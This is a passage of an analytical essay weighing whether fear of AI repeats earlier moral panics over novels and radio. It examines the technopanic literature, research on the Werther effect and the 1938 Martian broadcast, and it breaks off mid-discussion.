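# Is fear of AI another moral panic? AI worries compared with past alarms over novels, radio, video games and automation

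## The argument that fear of AI repeats old panics

People warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will take jobs, that it will harm the young, and that it may lead to a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. These warnings are alarms. An alarm here means a widely shared public warning that a technology will cause serious harm, whether or not the warning is right. A common reply, called the panic argument here, is that earlier generations feared novels, radio, comic books, video games and labour-saving machines, and that those fears look exaggerated today, so the fear of AI is probably exaggerated too.

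Versions of this argument were widespread in September 2026. On 14 September President Donald Trump wrote on social media that talk of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He was responding to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, who had asked for more government oversight of AI. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump grouped the fear of AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. Basu also reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks blames the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

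Four days later, the columnist Josh Hammer praised Trump's remark in *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026). He called the alarm a "baseless moral panic" and compared it to the Salem witch trials and the lockdowns, school closures and mask mandates of COVID-19. He conceded that a chatbot should not tell a troubled teenager how to harm herself, that AI should not help a man rob a bank, and that some specific regulations are "desirable, even necessary".

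Trump alleges a hoax, while Hammer alleges a panic. A hoax requires a deceiver, so anyone who alleges one needs evidence of deceit. A panic can be entirely sincere, and the evidence for it is a comparison between how much people fear and how much harm there is. Only Hammer argues from earlier panics to this one. His examples also show how loosely people use the term "panic", since they include both the witches of Salem, who did not exist, and COVID-19, which did. In the case of COVID-19, he objects to the response.

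### What a moral panic is

A moral panic is a burst of public alarm about a supposed threat to society's values that is out of proportion to the real harm. The term comes from British sociology of the late 1960s. Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, studied the public reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups whose disturbances at English seaside towns had caused an outcry in 1964. He described a recurring sequence that begins when a person, group or episode comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media stereotype it, editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions, and experts pronounce on causes and cures. The matter then fades, though it may lead to new laws. Cohen called the people blamed "folk devils".

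In an introduction to the 2002 edition, Cohen wrote that calling something a moral panic implies that people have exaggerated its extent or significance, compared either with what more reliable sources show or with more serious problems. It does not imply that the thing does not exist or that the reaction is pure fantasy.

One of his own examples illustrates the distinction. In February 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Liverpool murdered a two-year-old, James Bulger. The trial judge remarked that violent videos might be part of the explanation, and newspapers focused on one horror film, which the father of one of the boys had supposedly rented. *The Sun* staged a public burning of horror videos, and Scotland's largest video chain burnt its copies. Four months later a senior police inspector disclosed that checks on the family homes and rental lists had found neither that film nor anything like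 it. People were right about how terrible the murder was, but wrong about its cause and about how much they could infer about children in general from one exceedingly rare crime.

*Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009; first edition 1994) set out the five criteria that became the standard test for a moral panic. Suppose that teenagers in a small town have begun to ride electric scooters on the pavement. Concern means that people become markedly more worried than before, so residents write to the local paper and the council calls a meeting. Hostility means that people blame a particular group, and start to talk about "scooter louts" rather than collisions. Consensus means wide agreement that the riders are a serious menace, shared by the paper, the head teacher and the police as well as residents of the busiest street. Disproportionality means that people fear more harm than there is,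 as they would if the town talked only about scooters, which had injured three people that year, when cars had injured two hundred. Volatility means that the outcry starts suddenly and can end just as fast, perhaps when the weather turns cold.

Disproportionality is the most important criterion for a moral panic. A town that discovered a factory poisoning its well would also suddenly show concern, hostility and consensus, but nobody would call that a panic, because the reaction would fit the danger. In some cases the disproportion is easy to see. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite the sociologist Barry Glassner on "road rage", which American commentators declared a plague when it killed a couple of dozen motorists a year. Over the same period, drivers with raised blood alcohol were involved in roughly 16,000 road deaths a year, which attracted less concern.

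Other cases are harder to judge. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, points out that disputes about whether a reaction is proportionate tend to be intractable, because people are usually reacting to a potential threat and a sense of moral danger as well as to conduct that can be counted. He adds that the people involved think they are responding sensibly, and that the label "moral panic" nearly always comes from outsiders, who may simply not share their values.

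In *Moral panics and disproportionality*, Goode (2008) defends disproportion as a criterion, using the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s, when the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called the drug more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Goode compares LSD with alcohol, which did comparable or greater harm at the time but caused far less outrage. He also lists signs that a panic may be under way: atrocity stories circulate that turn out to be false, rare outcomes are presented as typical, and words such as "epidemic" and "scourge" multiply. In 1967 *Science* published a study that linked LSD to chromosome damage, and the news spread across the country, but a careful refutation four years later drew far less attention. Goode still insists that an activity can provoke a disproportionate reaction without being harmless. His method is limited for new technologies because it compares records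 of harm, and a technology whose worst feared effects lie in the future has no such record yet.

### From moral panic to technopanic

A technopanic is a moral panic about a new technology or medium. The media scholar Alice Marwick used the word in a 2008 essay about fears of sexual predators on MySpace, an early social network. In her account, technopanics concern new media, treat young people's use of those media as a sickness, and end in attempts to regulate the young or the companies that serve them. Adam Thierer gave the fullest statement of the idea in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (2013), a law review article published while he worked at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute at George Mason University.

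Thierer begins with the logic of appeals to fear, using a scheme from Douglas Walton, a theorist of argument. The first premise is that a situation is frightening, the second is that doing A will bring it about, and the conclusion is that you should not do A. In the debate on violent media, the frightening situation is that violent games make children violent, the second premise is that children who are allowed to play them will later behave aggressively, and the conclusion is that we should not let them play. Thierer raises four objections. The premises may lack solid evidence, since one thing can precede another without causing it. Upbringing, mental state and family circumstances may explain the behaviour better. Children differ, and many watch violence without ill effect. Finally, even if some depictions influence some children, a ban does not follow, because parents can screen what their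 children see and teach them how to deal with it.

Thierer calls such appeals logical fallacies or myths, but his objections do not support that strong a claim. A doctor makes a good argument of the same form when she tells a patient to stop smoking because it will damage his lungs. Thierer disputes the truth of the premises in his first three objections and the remedy in the last. These objections are a reason to check an appeal to fear, but whether the appeal is sound depends on the evidence for that particular harm.

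His second main idea is threat inflation, a term from the study of foreign policy for attempts by elites to create more concern than a disinterested analysis would justify. Thierer's examples include talk of a "digital Pearl Harbor" in debates about cybersecurity, and a claim by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American charity, that online child pornography was a $20 billion business. The charity could produce no evidence for that figure. He gives several reasons why inflated threats spread. Bad news attracts audiences, charities and security firms gain money or attention from it, and older people remember the past as better than it was. People also tend to expect media to sway others more than themselves, which is known as the "third-person effect". Researchers, journalists, activists and politicians then reinforce one another in what he calls a fear cycle. He says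 the harms include the public no longer listening to people who repeatedly raise false alarms, and real dangers being neglected.

Thierer's article argues against applying the precautionary principle to information technology. Under that principle, nobody should use an innovation until its makers can show that it will do no harm. He sets out four responses to technological risk, from the most to the least restrictive: prohibition; anticipatory regulation; resilience, by which he means education, transparency and tools that help people protect themselves; and adaptation, or learning by trial and error. He generally prefers resilience and adaptation for information technology, because a society that doesn't allow mistakes can't learn from them. He gives the example of Gmail, which some privacy advocates objected to in 2004 because Google matched advertisements to the words in users' emails.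 By mid-2012 about 425 million people were using the service, which shows that people accepted the practice but not whether they lost anything by it.

Thierer makes an exception for technologies with great potential for catastrophe, which he accepts it may be right to prohibit. Most governments forbid private citizens to own uranium, but nobody licenses hammers, though people sometimes kill with them. Trial and error works when a society can survive its errors and correct them. The dispute about AI therefore depends largely on whether AI is more like a hammer or more like uranium, which cannot be determined from the history of media panics.

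### The argument turned on AI

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, writers on technopanics began applying their argument to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and music. The first of several such applications was *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), published in May 2023 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. It describes a "tech panic cycle" with four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", few people know the technology and fear is low, until alarmists notice it. In "Rising Panic", journalists, politicians and threatened industries spread the alarm to its peak. "Deflating Fears" begins as the public tries the technology and finds it useful, and in "Moving On" the alarmists turn to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage and advised lawmakers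 to put rules aimed directly at it on hold until the hysteria had passed.

Grady and Castro's historical cases are printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. The composer John Philip Sousa warned in 1906 that recordings would degrade the art of singing. During the 1920s newspapers blamed jazz for suicides and murder, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. The American musicians' union feared for its members' work and in 1942 banned them from recording. Much of this now looks absurd, but not all of it does. Grady and Castro grant that Sousa had a legitimate point about composers' rights in their work, and the union gave up its ban in return for royalties. They also note that live music in the United States earns far more today than in the 1970s, but that is little evidence of what happened to the players of the 1930s and 1940s.

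Using the cycle to make predictions has a more basic problem, because the cycle always ends with the feared disaster failing to arrive and so leaves out alarms that prove correct. Justified and baseless alarms can look the same while they are still rising. The advice to wait for the fear to subside assumes that the fear is baseless.

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published the best-known version of the argument, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his firm, a16z. He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). He argues that every new technology that matters has set off a moral panic, from electric lighting and cars to radio and the internet. He grants that many new technologies have had bad outcomes,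 and that a panic does not mean there is nothing to worry about. But he objects that a panic inflates what may be a legitimate concern until people can no longer deal with serious ones.

Andreessen also questions the motives of those who warn about AI, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" for the sincere reformers and the profiteers who together brought about Prohibition. He counts researchers whose salaries depend on AI risk among the bootleggers. His own firm invests in companies that build AI, so the same suspicion applies to him. He accepts that the arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

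His answers rely less on the history of panics than the opening suggests. He considers five risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He does use that history on jobs, describing a fear that has recurred for hundreds of years and has never come true. On extinction, his main argument is that AI is not alive and has no goals, so the idea that it could decide to kill us is a category error. That is a claim about what AI systems are, and whether it is true doesn't depend on past panics. He accepts outright that AI will help bad people do bad things, and calls Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk.

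In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) collect examples of what they regard as extreme rhetoric. One is an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. They also list signs of technopanic in writing: quasi-religious language about godlike machines or end times, repeated allusions to *The Terminator* and similar films, calls for sweeping state control, and no mention of the downsides of such control.

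Yet they state that the label "does not mean that the underlying technologies are harmless", that algorithmic systems can pose real threats, and that many critics of AI have argued in a level-headed way. These caveats follow from their method, because their signs, like most of Goode's clues, are features of how people phrase a warning. A warning can be right or wrong whether its language is lurid or sober. Loose and frightening language is a fair reason to ask for better evidence, and it may well lead to bad law, but it is weak evidence about what the technology will do.

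### The argument step by step

Set out in full, the panic argument runs as follows.

1. New technologies and media have repeatedly set off public alarm.
2. Most of those alarms greatly overstated the harm.
3. Alarm about AI is a case of the same kind.
4. Nothing known about AI in particular is strong enough to outweigh that record.
5. Therefore alarm about AI probably overstates the harm.

The argument puts AI into a reference class, the set of past cases we compare a new one to when estimating how it will turn out. It then applies the base rate, the share of cases in that class that turned out a given way. If one past alarm in ten had been right, a new alarm about which we knew nothing else would start with a one-in-ten chance of being right. Andreessen lists examples instead of giving such a count, as do Grady and Castro. The blogger Scott Alexander is among those who doubt that such examples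 can support the conclusion.

People also use the argument for different purposes. Some use a weak form of it to urge initial scepticism. Since many past alarms were mistaken, they say, we should ask for evidence before joining a new one. This version requires only that premises 1 to 3 be roughly true, and it leaves open whether the new alarm is justified. Garland describes how Philip Jenkins worked in this way. Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet. He found instead that it was a substantial presence there, and wrote a book to raise concern about it. Thierer's point about the unsupported $20 billion figure is compatible with that finding, because a campaign can inflate its numbers about a real problem.

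The strong form of the argument is that we can dismiss the worry about AI. That conclusion requires premise 4, which history can't establish because it is a claim about the evidence on AI. Someone who dismisses the alarm without examining that evidence has assumed the premise. According to Garland, British criminologists made a similar mistake in the 1970s. Many used the term "moral panic" to dismiss claims that crime was rising, while recorded crime kept rising. By the end of the decade Jock Young, possibly the first writer to use the phrase in print, was leading a group of colleagues who insisted on taking crime seriously.

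Trump's posts amount to the strong form of the argument without the historical comparisons. Hammer comes close to that form when discussing catastrophe, and Grady and Castro act on it when they advise delay. Andreessen and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues state a weaker form, although their tone often suggests a stronger one. Several of them exempt some danger from the charge of panic, such as a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a criminal with a capable AI assistant. Once they do so, "alarm about AI" is no longer a single case, and each worry needs its own comparison with past alarms.

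Later research on novels, radio, comic books, video games and labour-saving machines bears on premise 2, the claim that past alarms mostly overstated the harm. The warning that leaded petrol was poisonous was right. That bears on premise 2 and also on premise 3, because a list of precedents for AI that includes comic books needs a reason to leave out leaded petrol. Whether premises 3 and 4 hold for AI depends on the evidence about jobs, young people who use social media and chatbots, and AI systems that escape human control. The premises may hold for only some of these worries.

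## Novels: the fear of reading in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries

The alarm over novels is among the oldest precedents cited by people who call fear of AI a moral panic. From the late eighteenth century into the nineteenth, critics in Britain, the German states and the United States warned that novels made readers idle, corrupted young women and weakened the mind. Many people also believed that Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) had led readers to kill themselves. That claim was more specific than the others, and researchers have tested a version of it since the 1970s.

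### What the critics feared

In November 1797, the London *Monthly Mirror* printed *Novel Reading, A Cause of Female Depravity*, a letter in which an unnamed correspondent called novels a "poison". The correspondent argued that novels teach a young woman that love is involuntary and that fate decides whom she will love, so if she is drawn to her best friend's husband, she takes the attraction for the will of Heaven and doesn't resist it. The correspondent reported three such cases in three years within a small circle, but did not mention how many novel readers in that circle had behaved well. A Boston magazine reprinted the letter in 1802.

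The physician Erasmus Darwin gave a milder warning in a plan for girls' education, also from 1797, saying that novels contained "many objectionable passages", according to Booth's *Advice to Young Ladies on Reading Novels* (2021). Booth adds that several women novelists gave their readers similar warnings.

Thomas Jefferson objected to novels partly because he thought they wasted time. In a letter of 14 March 1818 to Nathaniel Burwell, he called the passion for novels a great obstacle to good education. He wrote that it left "a bloated imagination, sickly judgment" and a disgust for the real business of life. But he exempted some novels as "useful vehicles for sound morality", according to William & Mary's archive summary of the letter.

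The English evangelical writer Hannah More feared a slower decline, writing in *Unprofitable Reading* (1820) that the constant habit of such reading "performs the work of a mental atrophy". She was comparing the mind to a wasting body, not reporting a medical finding, though her wording comes close to a claim that novels cause insanity. She also thought that novelists' excuses for adultery gradually brought readers closer to committing it.

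Other critics also used medical terms. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* lists "reading addiction", "reading fever" and "reading mania" among the names for the supposed disease. German critics were especially fond of such terms. In *The Reading Mania in Eighteenth-Century Germany*, Batts (2003) cites a 1794 essay on the "strange passion for reading" and the damage it did to domestic and public happiness. Critics also complained that novels undermined parents' authority and encouraged the sexes and the classes to mix. Some blamed novels for crime, and as late as 1894 a literary historian wrote that horror novels had influenced a man who murdered girls in Hamburg.

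People disagreed about whether novels as a whole were the problem. The novelist Clara Reeve presented the dispute in her 1785 dialogue, *The Progress of Romance*. One speaker, Hortensius, would ban all novels to keep out the bad ones. Another, Euphrasia, would separate works of "Genius, taste, and morality" from the rest and limit the harm from the others by moderate and practical means.

### New books and new readers

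The critics were reacting to a real change. Batts gives figures from the catalogues of the German book fairs, which do not cover everything publishers issued. Literature grew from 28 of the 978 books listed for 1700 (3%) to 1,098 of the 4,012 listed for 1800 (27%), while theology shrank from 430 books (44%) to 241 (6%).

People were also reading differently. Wittmann (1999), in *Was there a Reading Revolution at the End of the Eighteenth Century?*, describes a shift from "intensive" reading, in which a household reread the Bible and a few other books, to "extensive" reading, in which people looked for something new each time. He adds that the new habit did not replace the old one quickly or completely. As fathers stopped reading aloud to family and servants, they lost much of their control over what the household read. Lending libraries weakened that control further by letting people read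 books they could not afford to buy. A German journal complained in 1780 that even musketeers were having library books fetched to the guardhouse.

The same journal claimed that "there are those who read in every class". That may have been strictly true, but a mania had not seized the whole population. Batts estimates that no more than 15% to 20% of people in the German states could read in about 1800, and 90% of the population lived on the land. He mentions an examination of 47 inventories of possessions left by lower-class people when they died, 32 of which listed no books. The middle classes made most of the complaints and were also most of the readers.

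Reformers tried to supply better books. The Swiss educator Johann Heinrich Pestalozzi wrote a novel meant to improve its readers, *Leonard and Gertrude*, in the 1780s, but Batts judges that such works had little effect. German governments went further and suppressed many of the reading clubs, where members shared newspapers, journals and books, because they feared that an educated population would become revolutionary.

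### The Werther deaths

The hero of Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther* falls in love with Lotte, who is engaged to another man, and eventually kills himself. The book was a sensation, and young men copied Werther's blue coat and yellow waistcoat. Within months, a writer in the German newspaper *Reichspostreuter* wished the book had never been written and dreaded the possible consequences. Authorities in Leipzig, Copenhagen and Italy banned it, as the American sociologist David Phillips recounts in *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974). Goethe later wrote that some of his friends had thought they must turn poetry into reality and shoot themselves, and that the idea had then spread to the wider public.

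The strongest case is the death of a 17-year-old in Kiel in 1777. Newspapers reported that the novel lay on his table beside a note in which he asked to be buried like Werther. This is good evidence that the book shaped how he died, but he was also lovesick, and nobody can know whether he would have lived if he had never read it.

The evidence in other cases is weaker. Christel von Laßberg drowned in 1778 in Weimar, where Goethe lived. According to Pessimists Archive's *The 1774 Novel Blamed for Youth Suicide*, the evidence linking her death to the novel was a copy in her coat pocket. But so many young people owned the book that some of those who killed themselves would have had a copy even if it had no effect on anyone. Historians have since rejected another well-known case, that of a young woman who fell from a church tower in Munich.

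Pessimists Archive, which collects old fears about new technologies, reports that earlier writers attributed 19 suicides to the novel. Digitised German, Austrian and Swiss newspapers add another eight, the last from 1903, for a total of fewer than thirty in about 130 years. Rumoured numbers were much higher. In 1898 an Austrian newspaper exclaimed at how many thousands of suicides the novel had caused, and in 1915 another repeated a saying that the novel had caused more suicides than it contained letters.

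The true number could be higher than thirty, since families concealed suicides and editors sometimes chose not to report them. The *Reichspostreuter* said in 1777 that it knew of other cases but would not print them, to spare the bereaved. No reliable suicide statistics exist for the period, so nobody can check whether the rate rose after 1774. A few people probably did imitate Werther, but there is no proof of an epidemic.

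### From the novel to the front page

Phillips named the "Werther effect" after the novel, but he studied newspapers. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim had accepted that suggestion might hasten a few suicides but denied that it could raise a national total. Phillips tested this claim using American suicide statistics and the suicides that the *New York Times* reported on its front page between 1947 and 1967.

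Phillips estimated how many suicides to expect in a given month by averaging the totals for the same month in the previous and following years, which allows for both the season and any steady trend. For example, a Ku Klux Klan leader killed himself at the start of November 1965, after newspapers revealed that he was of Jewish descent. There were 1,639 suicides in the United States in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so 1,652 would be expected in November 1965 if the story had no influence. The actual number was 1,710, an excess of 58. Suicides rose after 26 of the 33 stories Phillips studied, and the average excess was also about 58 deaths per story. If the stories made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000.

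He then looked for other explanations. The rise in suicides began after the story appeared, whereas it should have begun earlier if a wave of despair had caused both the famous suicide and the others. The rise was also larger when the *New York Daily News* kept the story on its front page for more days. Suicides rose after the deaths of five presidents and fell after the deaths of three, roughly what chance would produce, so grief did not explain the rise either.

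Many researchers followed Phillips, with mixed results. An early meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of others, covered 55 studies of news reports and found that only 36% had detected an increase in suicides. It only counted positive findings, without measuring their size or separating good studies from bad. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) measured the size of the effects and assessed the quality of the studies. It covered 31 studies that compared suicides before and after news reports, and based its main results on the 20 with a lower risk of bias. Six of these researchers and one new colleague then applied the method to drama in *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (2021).

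The table gives their main results as rate ratios. A ratio of 1.13 means 13% more suicides than expected. The interval is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Portrayal and outcome | Studies | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| News of a celebrity's suicide: all suicides | 14 | 1.13 | 1.08 to 1.18 |
| News that names the celebrity's method: suicides by that method | 11 | 1.30 | 1.18 to 1.44 |
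| Each additional news report on suicide in general: all suicides | 5 | 1.002 | 0.997 to 1.008 |
| Fiction on screen: suicides | 2 | 1.18 | 1.09 to 1.27 |
| Fiction on screen: suicide attempts | 2 | 1.33 | 0.84 to 2.09 |

The first two rows support Phillips, but the third limits his finding, because ordinary reporting on suicide had no clear effect. The team also found signs of publication bias, in which studies that find nothing remain unpublished, and this may have inflated the estimates. Domaradzki (2021) reviewed 108 papers in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?* and concluded that most research points to a causal link. That is plausible, but these studies compare population totals, and nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the reports. Even so, researchers who study copycat killing call suicide "the best-established imitation effect" in *When severe violence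 becomes a script* (2026).

The evidence on fiction is much weaker than the table suggests. Phillips also reported that suicides in American soap operas led to real ones. Kessler and Stipp (1984), in *The impact of fictional television suicide stories on US fatalities*, found that he had relied on newspaper summaries of the plots and misdated eight of 13 episodes. When they used the right dates and daily figures, they found no effect. Gould and Shaffer, in *The impact of suicide in television movies* (1986), found that suicide attempts by teenagers in the New York area averaged 14 in the two weeks before each of four television films and 22 in the two weeks after. Niederkrotenthaler's team later rated that study at serious risk of bias.

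The figure of 1.18 for fiction comes from two studies of the same Netflix series, *13 Reasons Why* (2017), about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl. One used American data and the other Canadian. *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment* recounts critics' objection that suicides among adolescent boys were rising before the release. One of the research groups answers that Netflix was already promoting the series by then. None of the 12 studies in the 2021 meta-analysis was about a book, so the meta-analysis does not test the original claim about *Werther*.

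### Guidelines for reporting

The research led the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention to ask newspapers in 1987, after a rise in suicides on the Vienna underground, to stop or reduce reporting on them. Suicides and attempts there fell from 19 in the first half of that year to three in the second, according to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, and stayed low. The timing suggests that the guidelines worked, but there may have been other causes.

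The World Health Organization issued guidelines for reporting on suicide in 2000 and has revised them several times since. They advise journalists to leave out the method and location, avoid sensational headlines, take particular care with celebrities and say where people can find help. They also recommend stories about people who survived a suicidal crisis, because some studies have found fewer suicides after such stories. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom others talk out of killing himself. The *Reichspostreuter* similarly proposed in 1777 that someone write a novel like *Werther* that condemned suicide.

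Journalists have followed some of this advice. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries and found that the share of reports leaving out the suicide method rose by about a third after guidelines appeared. Only three studies measured suicides. Their combined rate ratio was 0.97 (interval 0.84 to 1.11), so it is still unclear whether the guidelines save lives.

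### How much of the alarm was justified

The most sweeping claims about novels were wrong. A reading mania could not have spread to most people in the German states, because they could not read. In 1797 the *Monthly Mirror*'s correspondent claimed that novels had made "woman" another name for infamy, which was absurd even then. Novel reading later became an ordinary pastime without destroying domestic happiness.

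It is harder to judge whether novels harmed some individual readers. Nobody at the time compared the conduct of novel readers with that of similar people who did not read novels. Batts suggests that readers' character mainly determined which books they chose, rather than the reverse, but he offers no measurements either. Some complaints were also about values. Novels may well have encouraged young people to choose their own friends and lovers, which their parents considered harmful but most people today would not.

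The fear of imitation was the soundest part of the alarm. Some vulnerable people do seem to copy suicides they have heard about, which also matters for chatbots. But the evidence is strongest for news of celebrity suicides, limited for television drama and almost absent for novels. The newspapers that condemned *Werther* may therefore have been more dangerous than the book. Their reports of the death in Kiel mentioned the novel on the table and the request for a burial like Werther's, the kind of detail that goes against today's guidelines for reporting suicide.

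## Radio: crime serials, the Martian broadcast and propaganda

Radio reached a mass audience much faster than the novel had. By 1935 the American industry claimed 78 million more or less regular listeners, a figure that Cantril and Allport (1935), in *The Psychology of Radio*, took from broadcasters' brochures. The two psychologists called radio "an agency of incalculable power for controlling the actions of men" and admitted that their profession had been unprepared for it. People feared radio for different reasons. Parents worried that crime serials gave children nightmares or made them delinquent. In 1938 newspapers reported that a play about Martians had driven the country to hysteria, which seemed to show how easily radio could cause mass panic. Others feared how a dictator might use radio.

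### Crime serials and children

American children loved crime, horror and detective serials, but many parents disapproved. Leick (2019), in *Movies and Radio*, describes parents' complaints about the hours children spent listening and the nightmares that followed. Magazine articles linked the serials and violent films to a supposed rise in juvenile delinquency, claiming that such stories taught children how to commit crimes.

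In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston published a study in the *Journal of Pediatrics* that seemed to support the parents. She studied 200 children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime on the radio and horror in the cinema. By addiction she meant a habit that children found very hard to break, even when they dreaded its after-effects. The psychologist Amy Orben cites the study as an example in her account of how panics about technology recur.

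Preston's study could not establish that the programmes harmed anyone, because the children had already chosen what to listen to. If the keenest listeners also slept worst, the serials might have kept them awake, but anxious children might also have been more drawn to frightening stories. Or some parents might have let their children listen to anything and stay up late, and the late nights could explain the poor sleep. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to follow children from before they started listening, or better still, assign some of them at random to go without. When the word "addiction" applies to more than half of a group of children, it may also describe little more than great enthusiasm for a popular pastime.

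Delinquency was easier to check, since researchers could compare boys who had been in trouble with boys who had not. The review *Classification of Educational Radio Research* (1941) reports that Ethel Shanas did this in neighbourhoods with high delinquency. Delinquent and non-delinquent boys there had much the same tastes, and both groups liked crime and mystery programmes best. Middle-class children elsewhere liked these programmes noticeably less. Researchers who had only compared poor districts with middle-class ones would have found that crime serials were more popular where delinquency was higher, and might have blamed the serials.

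Shanas's comparison is better evidence than Preston's on this point, but it doesn't rule out harm from the serials. If nearly every boy in a district listens, a slight harm to all of them would not show up as a difference between them. The review also mentions a few studies in which children in juvenile court often admitted that gangster programmes had influenced them. This is weak evidence, because a child in court has a good reason to blame the radio. The reviewers thought much more research was needed before anyone could say that these children would have stayed out of trouble without the programmes. They considered it equally possible that the serials gave children a harmless outlet for destructive impulses.

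Dennis (1998), in *Chills and thrills*, reviewed the popular and scientific periodicals of the 1930s and 1940s and found that most experts were reassuring about radio crime and adventure programmes. Influenced by psychoanalysis, they thought these were harmless for most listeners and perhaps even good for them, because the programmes released pent-up emotion. But Dennis found little research behind this view and little interest in the question among psychologists. Psychologists did little to study violence in the media until television arrived and theories of learning by imitation became popular in the early 1960s.

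In December 1939 a Dr Martin, director of the Australian Institute of Psychology, drew on his own childhood to answer a Queensland judge's remarks about radio thrillers. He had grown up reading "Deadwood Dicks", cheap novels about a Wild West outlaw, and did not think bloodthirsty stories did the slightest harm to "the average healthy youngster" (*Horrors Appeal To Small Boys*, National Library of New Zealand). He allowed that they might affect an occasional disturbed listener, as in a recent murder case. Martin's own experience shows very little about other children, although his exception for a vulnerable few resembles what researchers later found about reports of suicide.

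Josette Frank of the Child Study Association of America was also reassuring. In a pamphlet for parents, Frank (1949) expected that families would learn to use radio, films and comics "as we have learned to use books". By then the novel, once feared, had become the model of a harmless medium. But Frank was not a disinterested judge. She had worked with the producer Robert Maxwell on the radio serial *The Adventures of Superman*, according to *Therapeutic Horror*, a study of Maxwell's later programme *House of Mystery*. That programme ran from 1945 to 1949 and gave children the horror they wanted in a form meant to calm their fears.

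The claim that radio serials turned children into criminals never had good evidence behind it, and Shanas's comparison counts against it. Some children surely had nightmares, but that is a much smaller harm than becoming a criminal. The experts who dismissed the alarm seem to have been closer to the truth than the parents, though they had hardly any more data.

### The Martian broadcast

On the evening of 30 October 1938, the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) broadcast Orson Welles's adaptation of *The War of the Worlds*, the H. G. Wells novel in which Martians invade England. Welles moved the landing to New Jersey and told much of the story through imitation news bulletins that interrupted a programme of dance music. The next day's papers reported a national panic. A typical headline, in the Arizona Daily Star, was *Hysteria Sweeps Nation When Radio Reports Mythical War*. The paper's first-hand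 evidence was that excited listeners had kept its switchboard busy for half an hour.

Hadley Cantril, co-author of the 1935 book on radio, made the estimate that made the panic famous. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), he calculated that 6 million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them took it for news, and 1.2 million were frightened. The audience figure was a compromise between a higher number from a Gallup survey and a lower one from commercial ratings. The other two figures come from people's answers to interviewers. About 28% of listeners said they had believed the broadcast, and about 70% of those believers said it had frightened them.

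Cantril also tried to explain why people believed the play. In an extract printed by the trade magazine Broadcasting (1940), he showed that those who tuned in late were much more likely to take it for news. The Gallup survey found that 61% of listeners had missed the beginning, when an announcer introduced the play. In a CBS survey of 920 listeners, 54 had heard the programme from the start and still believed it, and 33 of them said that the interruption had seemed authentic. Their mistake was understandable, since real bulletins had repeatedly interrupted programmes in the same way only weeks before, during the crisis over Czechoslovakia.

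Readers soon made Cantril's figures sound more dramatic. Time's *Radio*, a review of his book, stated that the play scared 80% of its listeners in the South and 72% in the Midwest. These percentages can't describe all listeners if 1.2 million of the 6 million nationwide, or one in five, were frightened. They presumably describe only the people who had taken the play for news.

Historians have since disputed several parts of the story. The audience was probably smaller than Cantril thought. A telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening found only about 2% tuned to the play, according to the Library of Congress (2016), because most radio listeners preferred a popular ventriloquist on a rival network. W. Joseph Campbell, a historian of journalism, told Nisbet in *Halloween’s Media Myth* that Cantril had counted people who were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited" without defining any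 of these terms. The count could therefore include listeners who were excited by the play but did not panic.

Cantril's detailed interviews, mostly with people living near Princeton, are no better as a measure of the panic. According to the podcast Skeptoid, there were 135 interviewees, 100 of whom had come forward because the broadcast had scared them. Such interviews can help explain why some people were frightened, but they cannot show how common the fright was. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *From Mercury to Mars* (2013) points out that Cantril himself found that only a small percentage of listeners had reacted with anything like panic.

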